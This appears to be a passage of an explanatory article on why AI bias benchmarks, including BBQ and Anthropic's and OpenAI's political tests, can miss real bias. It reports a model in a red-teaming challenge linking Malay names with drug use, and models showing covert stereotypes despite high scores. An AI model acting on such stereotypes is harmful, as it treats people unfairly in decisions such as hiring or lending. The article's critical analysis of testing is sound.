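In most of these tests, the developer wrote the questions, chose the grader and decided what to publish. Anthropic also trained Claude towards traits such as discussing politics without revealing a political identity, then measured much the same behaviour. Training for behaviour that users want is reasonable, but it makes a high score less surprising. In Anthropic's favour, two competitors' models scored slightly higher than its own, and it released the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. Particle.news reports that researchers were calling for independent replication of OpenAI's political results.

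Averages can also hide serious failures. Anthropic's test has about nine pairs of requests per topic and gives every pair equal weight. A model that treated one side unfairly in all nine pairs about abortion, but treated both sides fairly in every other pair, would score 99.3%. The test also uses one short request at a time, so it can't detect a model that drifts towards a user's politics over a long conversation.

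All three measures mainly reflect American concerns. BBQ was built around stereotypes in the English-speaking United States, OpenAI's 2024 study used common American names, and Anthropic says it did not assess politics in other countries. A model could pass all three and still link Malay names with drug use, as one did in Singapore's red-teaming challenge, or treat speakers of Bavarian as uneducated.

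The most important limit of these scores is that a chatbot can do very well and still have covert biases. GPT-4 did well on BBQ but still relied on stereotypes in Bai and colleagues' other tests. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.1 did well in Anthropic's political test, but it showed clear stereotypes in its word associations when it answered without reasoning first.

These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model scores well on BBQ by recognising when it lacks information, and on the political test by giving two requests equal effort. Neither test forces the model to choose between two people, which is where covert bias tends to appear. A high score on either test is good evidence about the behaviour it measures, but weak evidence about hiring, lending or any other decision.

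A model's bias score in one setting may not predict how biased it will be in another, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment showed. No fixed set of questions can cover every employer's prompt, so employers also have to test these models in their own software.
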